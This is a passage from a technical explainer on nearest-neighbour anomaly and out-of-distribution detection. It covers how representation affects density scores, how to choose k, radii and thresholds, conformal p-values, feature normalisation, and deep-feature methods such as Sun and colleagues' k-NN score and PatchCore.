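Gu and colleagues don't say how quickly detection improves as data accumulate. Cai and colleagues do, for a score they call the bagged regularized k-distance. "Bagging" means computing a score on several random subsets and averaging the results. The method works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into B pairs of subsets.
2. In each pair, use the first subset to choose weights for the nearest neighbour, the second nearest and so on. The weights minimise an upper bound on the density error, which has one term for noise and one for bias.
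3. Measure the distances from x to its neighbours in the second subset, and add them up with those weights.
4. Average the B sums.

Cai and colleagues give the nearest neighbour the most weight, the opposite of Muhr and colleagues' schemes, and give neighbours beyond some rank no weight. They base the weights on average distances across a subset, so within each pair every input gets the same weights. This avoids the reversals that Muhr and colleagues' distance-based weights can cause.

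They prove that the density error shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, and that the AUC regret shrinks at least as fast. AUC regret is the gap between a score's AUROC and the best AUROC any score could reach. The best AUROC is below 100% because the proof assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole region where data occur, including among the normal points.

The rate is the same as the one obtained for a plain k-th distance by balancing bias against noise. Cai and colleagues do not claim a faster rate than existing methods, and they say that any sufficiently good neighbour density estimate would have similar guarantees. The advantage of their method is that it depends less on choosing k well. The theory also requires a density that changes gradually and never drops to zero inside the region, although they argue that both conditions can be relaxed.

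### "Unlikely" depends on the features

All of this treats low density as a sign of an anomaly, but density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose that out of 1,000 payments, ten lie within 50 cents of $10 and ten within $50 of $1,000. In dollars, the tenth-neighbour distance is about 0.5 for a $10 payment and 50 for a $1,000 payment, so the large payment looks a hundred times less likely. If the bank instead stores the natural logarithm of the amount, which holds the same information, both distances are about 0.05 and the two payments look equally unusual.

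A change of units is less harmful. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) explain in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear change multiplies every density by the same factor, which keeps their order. Neighbour scores can still change, because a circle drawn after stretching one feature is an ellipse in the old units and contains different neighbours. More data reduces this problem because the circles shrink, but it can't remove the effect of a logarithm, which changes the true densities by different factors in different places.

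Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and computing power, a detector should flag the same inputs after any continuous, reversible change of representation, because such a change neither adds nor removes information. Density-based scores badly violate this principle.

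- Replacing each coordinate with its percentile, given the coordinates before it, makes practically any distribution uniform. Every input then has the same density, and none stands out.
- Warping a single coordinate can give every point whatever density one likes, so an adversary could reverse the whole ranking.
- In two or more dimensions, a warp can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Training a network so that its features follow a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't solve the problem.

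These warps are worst cases, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely tamper with features like this. They argue that ordinary data have still passed through many transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind, such as the tuning of a camera's sensor. In one example, an image of 15,625 pixels is almost entirely near-black, with about one pixel in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports are correct only with 1/1001.) The white pixels are packed into such a tiny range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones. The dark grey pixels have a tenth of that density, even though people would call the white ones the outliers.

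A neighbour score can do better here than a perfect density model. With k = 5, the 16 or so white pixels are one another's neighbours and score about as low as the black ones, but with k = 50 their neighbours include black pixels more than 400 units away, so they get by far the highest scores. A large ball gives a biased estimate of the density at a point, and here the bias helps. This still depends on the colour scale, because a warp that brought white close to black would remove the advantage.

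Kasieczka and colleagues, physicists who search collision data for new particles, tested the objection on trained detectors. They worried that their field was adopting density scores without noticing the problem. They drew background events from a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and signal events from the same distribution shifted by 1. Two detectors trained only on background, an autoencoder and a network that estimates density directly, detected the signal reasonably well. When the researchers converted the data to percentiles, both detectors failed to find the signal. When they applied tanh(x + 2) instead, both systematically discarded the signal. The effects were smaller but not negligible on simulated collisions.

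One response is to assume, as Gu and colleagues do, that normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. A reversible warp can't make separate regions overlap, so which inputs count as anomalies no longer depends on the representation. But the width of the gap and the number of neighbours within that distance still do, so a warp can stop the score from finding the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption because adding any Gaussian noise to either source makes the two overlap.

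They find it more promising to divide the density of normal data by a guess at the density of anomalies. A warp multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Kasieczka and colleagues tested a classifier trained to tell pure background from a mixture with 10% signal, which in effect estimates such a ratio. It performed equally well in all three sets of coordinates. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) repeats for physicists that outlier methods miss any signal outside the low-density regions of the chosen representation, and that density ratios don't change with the representation.

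The same remedy can be applied to neighbour distances. If the density of anomalies f₁ is known, Cai and colleagues rank inputs by f₁(x)^(1/d) times the neighbour distance. In two dimensions, a distance then counts twice as much where anomalies are four times as common. But f₁ is rarely known, and using the plain neighbour distance amounts to assuming that it is constant. Sun and colleagues' theorem also requires this assumption of evenly spread anomalies, which can hold only in some representations. For example, frauds spread evenly over dollar amounts are not spread evenly over their logarithms. Choosing the features therefore also means choosing, usually without saying so, where anomalies are expected.

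## How should k, the radius and the alarm threshold be chosen?

Density theory gives the rate at which k should grow with the amount of data, but not a usable value. In practice, a good k depends largely on how many similar, undetected anomalies the reference set contains and on the size of its smallest group of normal examples.

### Clumps of anomalies and small normal groups

Suppose a bank stores 62 payments. Fifty are everyday purchases, one at each whole dollar from $1 to $50. Eight are rents, from $900 to $907, and four are unnoticed frauds, from $500 to $503. Three new payments arrive: a purchase of $25.50, a fraud of $504 and a rent of $908. Their k-th neighbour distances, in dollars, are as follows.

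| k | Purchase | Fraud | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 396 | 5 |
| 8 | 3.50 | 399 | 8 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 400 | 405 |

Up to k = 4, the new fraud scores the same as the new rent because its nearest neighbours are all stored frauds. There are only four stored frauds, so at k = 5 its fifth neighbour is a rent $396 away. There are only eight stored rents, so at k = 9 the new rent's ninth neighbour is not a rent, and the new rent becomes the most anomalous of the three payments. Only values of k from 5 to 8 rank the fraud above the rent.

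The summed distance has the same lower limit on k but a higher upper limit. At k = 9 it is 2,000 for the fraud and 441 for the rent, because five of the fraud's nine neighbours are far away and only one of the rent's is. It ranks the fraud above the rent up to k = 15.

A good k exists here only because the rents outnumber the frauds. With eight stored frauds and four rents, no k would put the fraud on top. The distances carry no information about which small group is legitimate, so somebody has to know roughly how large a clump of anomalies could be and how rare a normal case may get. (If the bank scores the stored frauds themselves, as in outlier detection, each has only three companions and k = 4 is enough.)

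Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016), in *On the evaluation of unsupervised outlier detection*, found signs of clumping in real data. They took a dataset of heart recordings, counted the suspect and pathological ones as anomalies, and made versions in which anomalies were between 2% and 22% of the data. As the percentage rose, 12 detection methods on average put a smaller share of the anomalies at the top of their rankings, after correction for chance. Campos and colleagues suggest that the anomalies begin to form a cluster.

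At k = 1, a single stray point in the reference set can make a nearby anomaly look normal. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) describes a detector of AI-generated images that worked about equally well for k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 but poorly for k = 1. The reference set contained a few stray points, and some fakes lay close to one of them. With k = 10, the score no longer depends on one stray neighbour alone.

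### How much k matters in experiments

Campos and colleagues ran 12 nearest-neighbour methods on variants of 23 datasets for k from 1 to 100, about 1.3 million runs. With the best k for each dataset, the k-th distance and the summed distance did not differ significantly in AUROC. Averaging over k values within about 5 of the best lowered AUROC for every method, and averaging over the whole range lowered it further. Both distance scores were among the methods that lost least, so they are reasonable choices for someone who has to guess k.

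The study doesn't include the radius count, and finding the best k requires labelled anomalies, which most users lack. Campos and colleagues criticise papers that compare methods at one arbitrary k, since two methods can perform best at different values of k. They have put the datasets and graphs of all the results online, so an analyst with similar data can check how quickly performance drops away from the best k.

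For neural network features, Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose among them with a validation procedure from earlier out-of-distribution (OOD) research. The chosen values look very different in absolute terms, but less so relative to the number of images per class.

| Reference set | Images per class | Chosen k | k as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
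| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of larger photographs) | about 1,000 | 1,000 | about 100% |
| a random 1% of ImageNet | about 10 | 10 | about 100% |

The last two rows follow from counting. Discarding 99% of the images at random leaves about 10 in a ball that used to hold 1,000, so dividing k by 100 keeps the ball about the same size. The average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%, and k = 10 was the best of the values tried on the smaller set. A published k is therefore more useful as a fraction of the reference set than as an absolute number, at least when the smaller set is a random sample of the larger one.

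Despite the example of the rents, a k as large as a whole class can work on ImageNet. Its classes are all about the same size, so a large k raises the scores of normal images similarly in every class. If the reference set had a few rare classes, the same k would reach beyond them and give their members higher scores than other normal images.

Sun and colleagues found that the k-th and mean distances perform alike on the full ImageNet set, averaging results over four collections of OOD images. Together with Campos and colleagues' result, this suggests that choosing a sensible k matters more than choosing between the two distances.

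The choice of k may matter more than *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* suggests. The paper compares k = 1, 10 and 100 on radar images and treats the differences as insignificant, but all four networks examined in detail flagged fewer real radar images at k = 100 than at k = 1. For one of them, the share fell from 30.3% to 18.2%.

### Why a radius is harder to carry over

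The radius must be retuned whenever the features change, because the number of examples inside it depends heavily on how many features there are. If 10,000 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every feature, a ball of radius 0.18 away from the edges holds about 1,000 of them with two features, about 10 with five and, on average, 0.0009 with ten. With ten features, nearly every input therefore has a count of zero. Using the distance to the k-th neighbour with k = 10 avoids this, because the ball grows until it contains ten points.

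Gowanlock, Trilling and colleagues (2024), in *The Solar System Notification Alert Processing System (SNAPS)*, searched for unusual asteroids among 31,693, using all 32,752 combinations of two or more of 15 features. For each combination, they had to estimate a range of plausible radii from a sample of distances. On average, an asteroid had 0.1% of the dataset as neighbours at the smallest radius and 15% at the largest. For one set of five features, these radii were 0.036 and 0.171. They used the same range of k, from 2 to 4,096, for every combination.

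In an example with ten points, the radius count also does badly. Six of the points have exactly two neighbours within the chosen radius, so the count cannot rank them against each other, while the mean distance to the three nearest neighbours gives ten different values.

Gowanlock and colleagues also use a hybrid score, the average distance to the neighbours inside the radius. It has a worse flaw, because it ignores how many neighbours there are. One of the ten points has a single neighbour inside the radius, at distance 0.46. Another has four, more than any other point, at an average distance of 0.55. The hybrid score ranks the second point as more anomalous, although its three nearest neighbours are closer on average (0.53, compared with 0.91 for the first point).

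A fixed radius makes sense when distance has a physical meaning. A coastguard looking for ships off their usual routes can count how many past voyages came within five kilometres of a ship's position. Someone who knows how ships navigate can justify that radius without trying dozens of others. The count below which a ship is flagged still has to grow with the number of stored voyages. A distance of 0.4 between two feature vectors from a neural network has no such physical meaning, and retraining the network may change what it corresponds to.

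### Choosing k without labelled anomalies

Gowanlock and colleagues had no list of known outliers, so they chose k and the radius by comparing rankings. For k the procedure is:

1. Rank the asteroids at each k on a grid from 2 to 4,096, and keep the top 1% of each ranking, about 317 asteroids.
2. For each k, calculate what share of its list also appears in the list for k = 2, and what share appears in the list for k = 4,096.
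3. Choose the k for which these two shares are closest.

The smallest k reacts too much to the local spacing of points and the largest too little, so the rule assumes that a good value should agree about equally with both. In a small example for the radius, using lists of ten outliers, the middle setting shares four outliers with the smallest and five with the largest, so the rule picks it. This makes the choice reproducible, which is of some use with 32,752 feature combinations. But nothing shows that equal overlap helps find more real anomalies, and the result depends on the smallest and largest values tried.

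Another approach is to compare scores from several values of k, which first requires putting them on a common scale, since r_k always grows with k. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) uses the score

a(x) = log r_k(x) − (log k)/d.

The correction comes from the density estimate, which is proportional to k/r_k^d. Taking its logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by d gives a(x), up to an additive constant. In two dimensions, if the tenth neighbour is at distance 0.1 and the density stays constant, the hundredth is at about 0.316. The raw distances differ by a factor of about three, but a(x) is −3.45 for both. For network features, the right value of d is uncertain, because the data may vary in far fewer directions than there are coordinates.

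Letting the data choose k also makes the false alarm rate harder to determine. Suppose a bank scores each payment with ten values of k, gives each score a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and raises an alarm if any score exceeds its threshold. The overall false alarm rate is 5% if the ten scores always agree and about 40% if they are independent. Scores for nearby values of k agree closely, so the true rate will be between these two figures, but the bank can't calculate it from the individual thresholds alone.

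Selective inference, a branch of statistics for testing hypotheses on the same data that suggested them, can correct for this. The 2025 method uses it to control the probability of a false detection, whether the user fixes k or a heuristic picks it. A cruder remedy is to score each point by its largest a(x) over all ten values of k and set one threshold for that score. Cai and colleagues' bagged method, also from 2025, learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of relying on a single k.

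### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The alarm threshold should come from a calibration set of normal examples that were not used to build the detector. The user scores each calibration example against the reference set, then chooses the threshold so that the desired share of these scores, such as 5%, exceeds it. The reference set may be the network's training data, as it was for Sun and colleagues, as long as the calibration examples are new.

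Scoring the reference examples against one another saves data, but the search must skip each example itself. If the reference examples are also the training data, a threshold based on these scores can be too low and raise too many alarms. Training pulls images of the same class together in feature space, including awkward ones that the network would have placed badly had they been new. The distances among training images can therefore be smaller than the distances from new normal images to the training set.

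In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a detector with a threshold set from the reference set's own distances, and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new normal images, depending on the network and on k. At worst, that is 70% more false alarms than planned. The network's tighter fit may not be the only cause. The new images showed their targets from a slightly higher angle, and the reference set consisted of noisy copies of simulated images, about a dozen per original, which would give its members unusually close neighbours.

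### Conformal p-values

A calibration set can also say how unusual each score is. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a simple way to do this that works with any anomaly score. With m calibration examples, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the score of x) / (m + 1).

If m = 999 and four calibration scores are at least as extreme, p(x) = 5/1,000 = 0.005.

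For any t, a normal input gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. This holds for any distribution, provided that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples. The 1,000 scores are then in random order, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being among the five most extreme is therefore 5 in 1,000, and ties can only make the p-value larger. The added 1 counts the new input itself. Without it, an input more extreme than the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero. The smallest possible value is 1/(m + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration examples.

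The probability that an input with a p-value of 0.005 is normal also depends on how common anomalies are and what scores they get, so it can't be read as 0.5%. Valid p-values also don't guarantee that anomalies will be detected. Random scores give valid p-values too, but they detect anomalies only by chance.

The probability is also an average over calibration sets, whereas a user has only one. With 999 calibration examples and alarms at p ≤ 0.005, the long-run false alarm rate for a particular set lies between about 0.2% and 0.9% in nine cases out of ten. It exceeds 0.5% in about 44% of cases, and the excess lasts for as long as the detector runs. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.5%, the user would have to flag an input only when at most one calibration score is as extreme as the input's score, rather than at most four. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give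 this kind of assurance for all thresholds at once, but the detector may miss more anomalies as a result.

None of this holds if normal inputs change after calibration. In the radar experiment, the reference images had heavy artificial noise. On simulated images without the noise, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% at k = 1 across the four networks, despite the 1% target. The networks still classified more than 90% of the flagged images correctly, so most of these would have been false alarms for anyone who wanted warning of mistakes.

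### Many inputs, one calibration set

If each alarm takes up an investigator's time, a bank may care less about the share of normal payments it flags than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that turn out to be normal. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate by setting the threshold from the whole batch of p-values. To keep the rate at or below 10% among 1,000 payments, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × i/1,000, and flags the i payments with the smallest p-values.

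With 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so i must be at least 10 and the procedure flags either no payments or at least ten. With 9,999 examples, it can flag a single payment if that payment is extreme enough.

The p-values are not independent because they all share one calibration set. If that set lacks extreme scores, every new input looks a little more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average. Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to judge whether a batch contains any anomalies, gives too many false alarms under this dependence unless its critical value is raised. With three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, the uncorrected test has a false alarm rate of about 20.5% in large samples instead of the intended 5%.

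### When no clean data exist

Anomalies in the calibration set push the threshold up. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration examples are anomalies and have the ten highest scores. If the user aims to flag 5% of inputs, the threshold is the 50th-highest score, and about 4% of normal inputs exceed it, which is tolerable. If the user aims to flag 1%, the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring anomaly in the set, and the detector misses every new anomaly that scores lower.

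Talagala, Hyndman and colleagues (2019) had no clean records for the sensors they studied in two Australian rivers. In *A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data*, they tested eight anomaly scores, including the summed neighbour distance, and set the threshold with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Extreme value theory can be used to estimate how rare a score is even when it exceeds every typical score on record, which is not possible with a conformal p-value. But it requires an assumption about how quickly normal scores become rarer at the high end, where there are few data to check it.

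## Which features should the distances be measured in?

Tuning k and the threshold helps only if the distances separate anomalies from normal inputs, and that depends on the features. With a few plain attributes, the user mainly has to decide how to scale them. With images, the user has to choose a network, a layer, and how to process the features before storing them.

### Scaling plain attributes

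Suppose a bank records each payment's amount in dollars and the hours since the previous payment. The standard deviation is $50 for the amounts and 6 hours for the gaps between payments. A new payment of $60 arrives 2 hours after the last one, and the bank compares it with two stored payments.

| Stored payment | Distance in dollars and hours | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| $63 after 20 hours | 18.2 | 3.00 |
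| $90 after 3 hours | 30.0 | 0.62 |

In the original units, the $63 payment is the nearer neighbour. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation makes the $90 payment nearer, because a gap of 18 hours is unusual and a difference of $30 is not. It also changes every other distance in the dataset, so all three neighbour scores change.

Another common choice is to rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1, as Knorr and Ng did for some of their hockey statistics. Extreme values can distort both scales. If one of 1,000 stored payments is for $10,000, a scale from 0 to 1 squeezes all amounts below $100 into its lowest 1%. The standard deviation also rises, from $50 to about $320. Ordinary differences in amount then barely affect the distance, so one anomaly in the reference set can hide others. Dividing by the range of the middle half of the values avoids this.

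Equal scales also give every attribute equal influence, even those that have nothing to do with fraud, so somebody still has to choose which attributes to include.

### Mahalanobis distance

Scaling attributes one at a time ignores the way they vary together. Take two attributes with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but the second is much stranger, because the two attributes almost always rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

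D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each attribute and the covariance of each pair. D is 1.03 for the first point and 4.47 for the second. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each attribute by its standard deviation.

The usual detector based on Mahalanobis distance computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that this detector implicitly models every class as a normal distribution with the same shape. At test time it needs only the means and the matrix, not the stored examples.

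### The deep-feature method, step by step

Raw pixels make poor features. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change most of the numbers in the image without changing anything that matters. The hidden layers of a classifier respond less to such shifts and more to what is in the picture, which is why Sun and colleagues measure distances there. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and record the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class outputs. This gives a feature vector φ(x), which has 2,048 numbers for their ImageNet network.
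2. Divide each vector by its own length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Store the results as the reference set.
4. Treat a new image in the same way and compute r_k, the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored one.
5. Flag the image if r_k exceeds the threshold.

After step 2, the distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. For any vectors u and v, ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v. If both have length 1, the product u·v is the cosine of the angle θ between them, so

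‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, or an angle of 29°, and a distance of 1 corresponds to 60°. Because distance increases as cosine falls, ranking inputs by the k-th smallest distance is the same as ranking them by the k-th largest cosine. Ranking by summed distance matches ranking by summed cosine exactly only if the distances are squared before they are added.

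### Results on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues tested the method on networks trained in two ways. Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss, trains a network to give the correct class a high probability. Supervised contrastive learning trains it to give images of the same class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the k-th neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance on both kinds of network.

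| OOD images | Mahalanobis, ordinary loss | k-th neighbour, ordinary loss | Mahalanobis, contrastive | k-th neighbour, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.24 | 27.97 | 1.51 | 2.42 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.73 | 18.50 | 6.09 | 1.78 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.02 | 24.68 | 33.60 | 20.06 |
| Textures | 23.21 | 26.74 | 12.98 | 8.09 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.50 | 47.84 | 28.41 | 23.02 |
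| Average | 37.94 | 29.15 | 16.52 | 11.07 |

The neighbour distance has a better average than Mahalanobis distance with both losses. With the ordinary loss, though, Mahalanobis distance does better on three of the five collections, and its average is worse because of very poor results on LSUN and Places365. The case for the neighbour distance is stronger with contrastive training, where it does better on four of the five.

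Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of Mahalanobis distance to its assumption that the features of each class are normally distributed, and a statistical test did reject normality for each class. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality even when the departure from it is small, so the rejection alone doesn't show how much the assumption worsens detection.

The neighbour method's FPR95 fell from 29.15% to 11.07% with contrastive training, a much larger change than switching between the two distances made. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100.

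### Reading the ImageNet results

On ImageNet with contrastive training, the neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 38.47%, against 63.24% for Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues report this 24.77-point difference in their abstract. The results with the ordinary loss are less favourable. The table compares them with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs.

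| OOD images | Energy, ordinary loss | k-th neighbour, ordinary loss | k-th neighbour, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 55.72 | 59.77 | 30.18 |
| SUN (scenes) | 59.26 | 68.88 | 48.99 |
| Places (scenes) | 64.92 | 78.15 | 59.15 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 10.90 | 15.55 |
| Average FPR95 | 58.41 | 54.43 | 38.47 |
| Average AUROC | 86.17 | 84.37 | 90.91 |

On the ordinary network, the neighbour distance beats the energy score on average only because of Textures, a collection of close-up surfaces that look very unlike ImageNet's objects. Over the other three collections it averages 68.9% and the energy score 60.0%. Its average AUROC is also lower. (The paper prints its average FPR95 as 54.68, but the four entries average 54.43. The slip doesn't affect the ranking.)

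Sun and colleagues also claim an improvement of 18.01 points over the best competing method, ODIN, another score based on the classifier's outputs. ODIN's 56.48% comes from the ordinary network, so the comparison changes both the training and the score. Müller and Hein tested both kinds of score on one contrastively trained network of the same type, with five collections of OOD images. The neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 47.0% and the energy score 47.3%. On this evidence, most of the 18 points come from better features, which also help other scores.

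A network can also learn such features without contrastive training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with the ordinary loss. On the same four collections, the neighbour distance averaged 38.0%, about the same as with the contrastive network, and Mahalanobis distance averaged 63.2%.

### Why dividing by the length matters

On the contrastive ImageNet network, dividing each feature vector by its length lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points. Without this step, FPR95 would have been about 99.5%, so the detector would have accepted almost every OOD image as in-distribution.

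The reason is that normal images had longer feature vectors than OOD images in this network, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a normal image and its nearest stored neighbour both have feature vectors of length 20, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. The distance is √(400 + 400 − 720) = 8.9. An OOD image has a vector of length 5, and its nearest neighbour is one of the shorter stored vectors, with length 8 and a cosine of 0.6. That distance is √(25 + 64 − 48) = 6.4, so the OOD image looks more normal. Once all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the distances are 0.45 for the normal image and 0.89 for the OOD image, so the OOD image correctly gets the higher anomaly score.

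Müller and Hein caution that OOD features are not shorter in every network. They also found that Mahalanobis distance tends to give low anomaly scores to images with short feature vectors, whether or not the images are normal. Blank and single-colour images often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. One network's Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of 17 tests on artificial images of this kind, but none after the feature vectors were divided by their lengths. A test counted as failed when FPR95 was 10% or more.

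Across 44 ImageNet networks, the division lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%, and worsened the result in only three networks. The neighbour distance, which already included the division, averaged 48.9%. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on ordinary networks, the standard Mahalanobis detector uses undivided features, so some of the neighbour method's advantage there may come from the division, which Mahalanobis distance can also use.

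Dividing each vector by its length discards its magnitude, which can ruin the anomaly scores when the features are plain attributes. The vectors for a payment of $10 after 1 hour and one of $1,000 after 100 hours point in the same direction, so the distance between them becomes zero.

### Which layer, and whether to clip

A network trained contrastively has an extra part, the projection head, which compresses the features to 128 numbers during training. Sun and colleagues got better results on every OOD dataset when they measured distances in the penultimate layer instead of the projection head. They suggest that the penultimate layer preserves more information because it is larger.

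ReAct caps every activation at an upper limit. This removes the very high activations that OOD images sometimes produce in a few coordinates. With ReAct, the average FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 38.47% to 26.45%.

Liu and colleagues did not see this gain. On the same type of network and the same four image collections, the neighbour distance scored 39.45% alone and 39.11% with ReAct. The two groups' scores without ReAct are nearly equal, so the difference probably lies in how each group applied the clipping, such as the limit it chose. Clipping is worth testing on your own network before you rely on it.

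### Features from a network trained on other images

Sun and colleagues needed labelled normal images to train their networks. Two years earlier, in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) had skipped that training. They ran the normal images through a network already trained on ImageNet and scored each new image by the mean squared distance to its k nearest neighbours.

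In the main test, one CIFAR-10 class was normal and the other nine were anomalous. The neighbour method had an average AUROC of 92.5% over all ten choices of the normal class. The best competing method, which learned features from the normal images alone by predicting how they had been rotated and shifted, averaged 90.1%. About two thirds of the difference comes from the airplane class. With airplanes as the normal class, the neighbour method scored 93.9% and the competing method 77.5%.

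The pretrained network also had an advantage over its competitor because it had already learned to distinguish things like those used as anomalies. Its million labelled training photographs include many animals and vehicles. Bergman and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing on images unlike those in ImageNet. With the pretrained network, AUROC was 92.2% on aerial photographs, compared with 83.2% for the competitor, and 82.9% on microscope images of white blood cells, compared with 60.5%.

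Pretrained features are especially useful when normal examples are scarce. On a set of flower photographs with ten training images per species, they gave an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 65.9% for the method that had to learn from those images.

The results were much weaker when the normal images covered several CIFAR-10 classes, with an AUROC of 71.7%. This is probably because a wider range of normal images leaves fewer directions in which an anomaly can stand out. For example, a new kind of animal is easy to detect when the reference set contains only airplanes, but harder when it contains cats, dogs and deer.

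### Patches for small defects

A single feature vector for the whole image can miss a small flaw. If a network averages its features over 784 patches of a photograph, a patch with a scratch contributes only 0.13% of the average. Factories care about such flaws, so industrial inspection methods compare parts of images.

*Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (2020) uses whole-image features to find the normal images most similar to the test image, then compares the test image with them pixel by pixel. According to *PANDA* (2020), this method, known as SPADE, joins features from the first three blocks of the network for each pixel. Early layers keep fine detail, and later ones carry more information about what the object is.

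PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), stores patch features from all the normal images together. It takes them from the middle layers of an ImageNet network because the deepest layers have a coarser spatial resolution and are specialised for telling ImageNet's classes apart, which has little to do with finding a dent in a metal part. Sun and colleagues use the penultimate layer instead because they look for objects of the wrong kind, whereas a dented part is still the right kind of object.

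*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version of PatchCore that extracts 784 patch features from each image, or about 200,000 for a typical product with 200 to 300 normal images. A patch's score is its mean distance to the nine nearest stored patches, and an image's score is the highest of its patch scores. The patch scores also form a map of where the defect is.

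Taking the highest patch score makes the detector sensitive to small defects, but it also gives each normal image 784 chances to cause a false alarm. If patches were independent, an image-level false-alarm rate of 5% would require a rate of only 0.0065% per patch. Neighbouring patches are similar, so the per-patch rate can be higher than this, but the threshold should still be set from the scores of whole images.

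PatchCore keeps only a subset of the 200,000 patches. It repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already kept, so that every discarded patch has a close representative in the subset. This saves time and memory but changes the meaning of the score. A common background patch and a rare but normal edge patch can end up with equally many representatives, so a neighbour distance now measures how far a patch lies from anything seen in a normal image, however rare, instead of estimating density. The selection also tends to keep stray patches because they are far from all the others. If the normal images include a defective part by mistake, its defect is likely to stay in the reference set.

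*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) applies to patch features the kind of scaling described earlier for plain attributes. Before searching for neighbours, it whitens the features, transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The Euclidean distance between two whitened patches equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals, so the method accounts for correlated features while still comparing each patch with stored examples.

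### Foundation models

Newer work replaces the ImageNet network with a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data for use in many tasks. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such models without further training. With ImageNet as the normal data, neighbour distances in the features of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, gave an average FPR95 of 29.27% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, had an average of 54.23%, even when the researchers picked the best of four anomaly scores for it.

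They suggest that captions describe an image only in general terms, while DINOv2's training makes it retain details. If so, the training task matters as well as the size of the model. They also report an FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on two collections they describe as more challenging. It is odd that detection was much easier on these harder images.

The 29.27% is well below Sun and colleagues' 38.47%, but DINOv2 has a different architecture and learned from far more images. Its training images may also have included pictures much like the OOD ones. That doesn't matter for deciding whether a photograph belongs with the reference set, but it makes the test a poor guide to how DINOv2 would handle something entirely new to it.

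Further training on the normal data can make detection worse, as it did on three of the four collections when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet. They blame the difficulty of drawing boundaries between so many classes. The network may also have lost features that it didn't need to separate the 1,000 known classes, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats.

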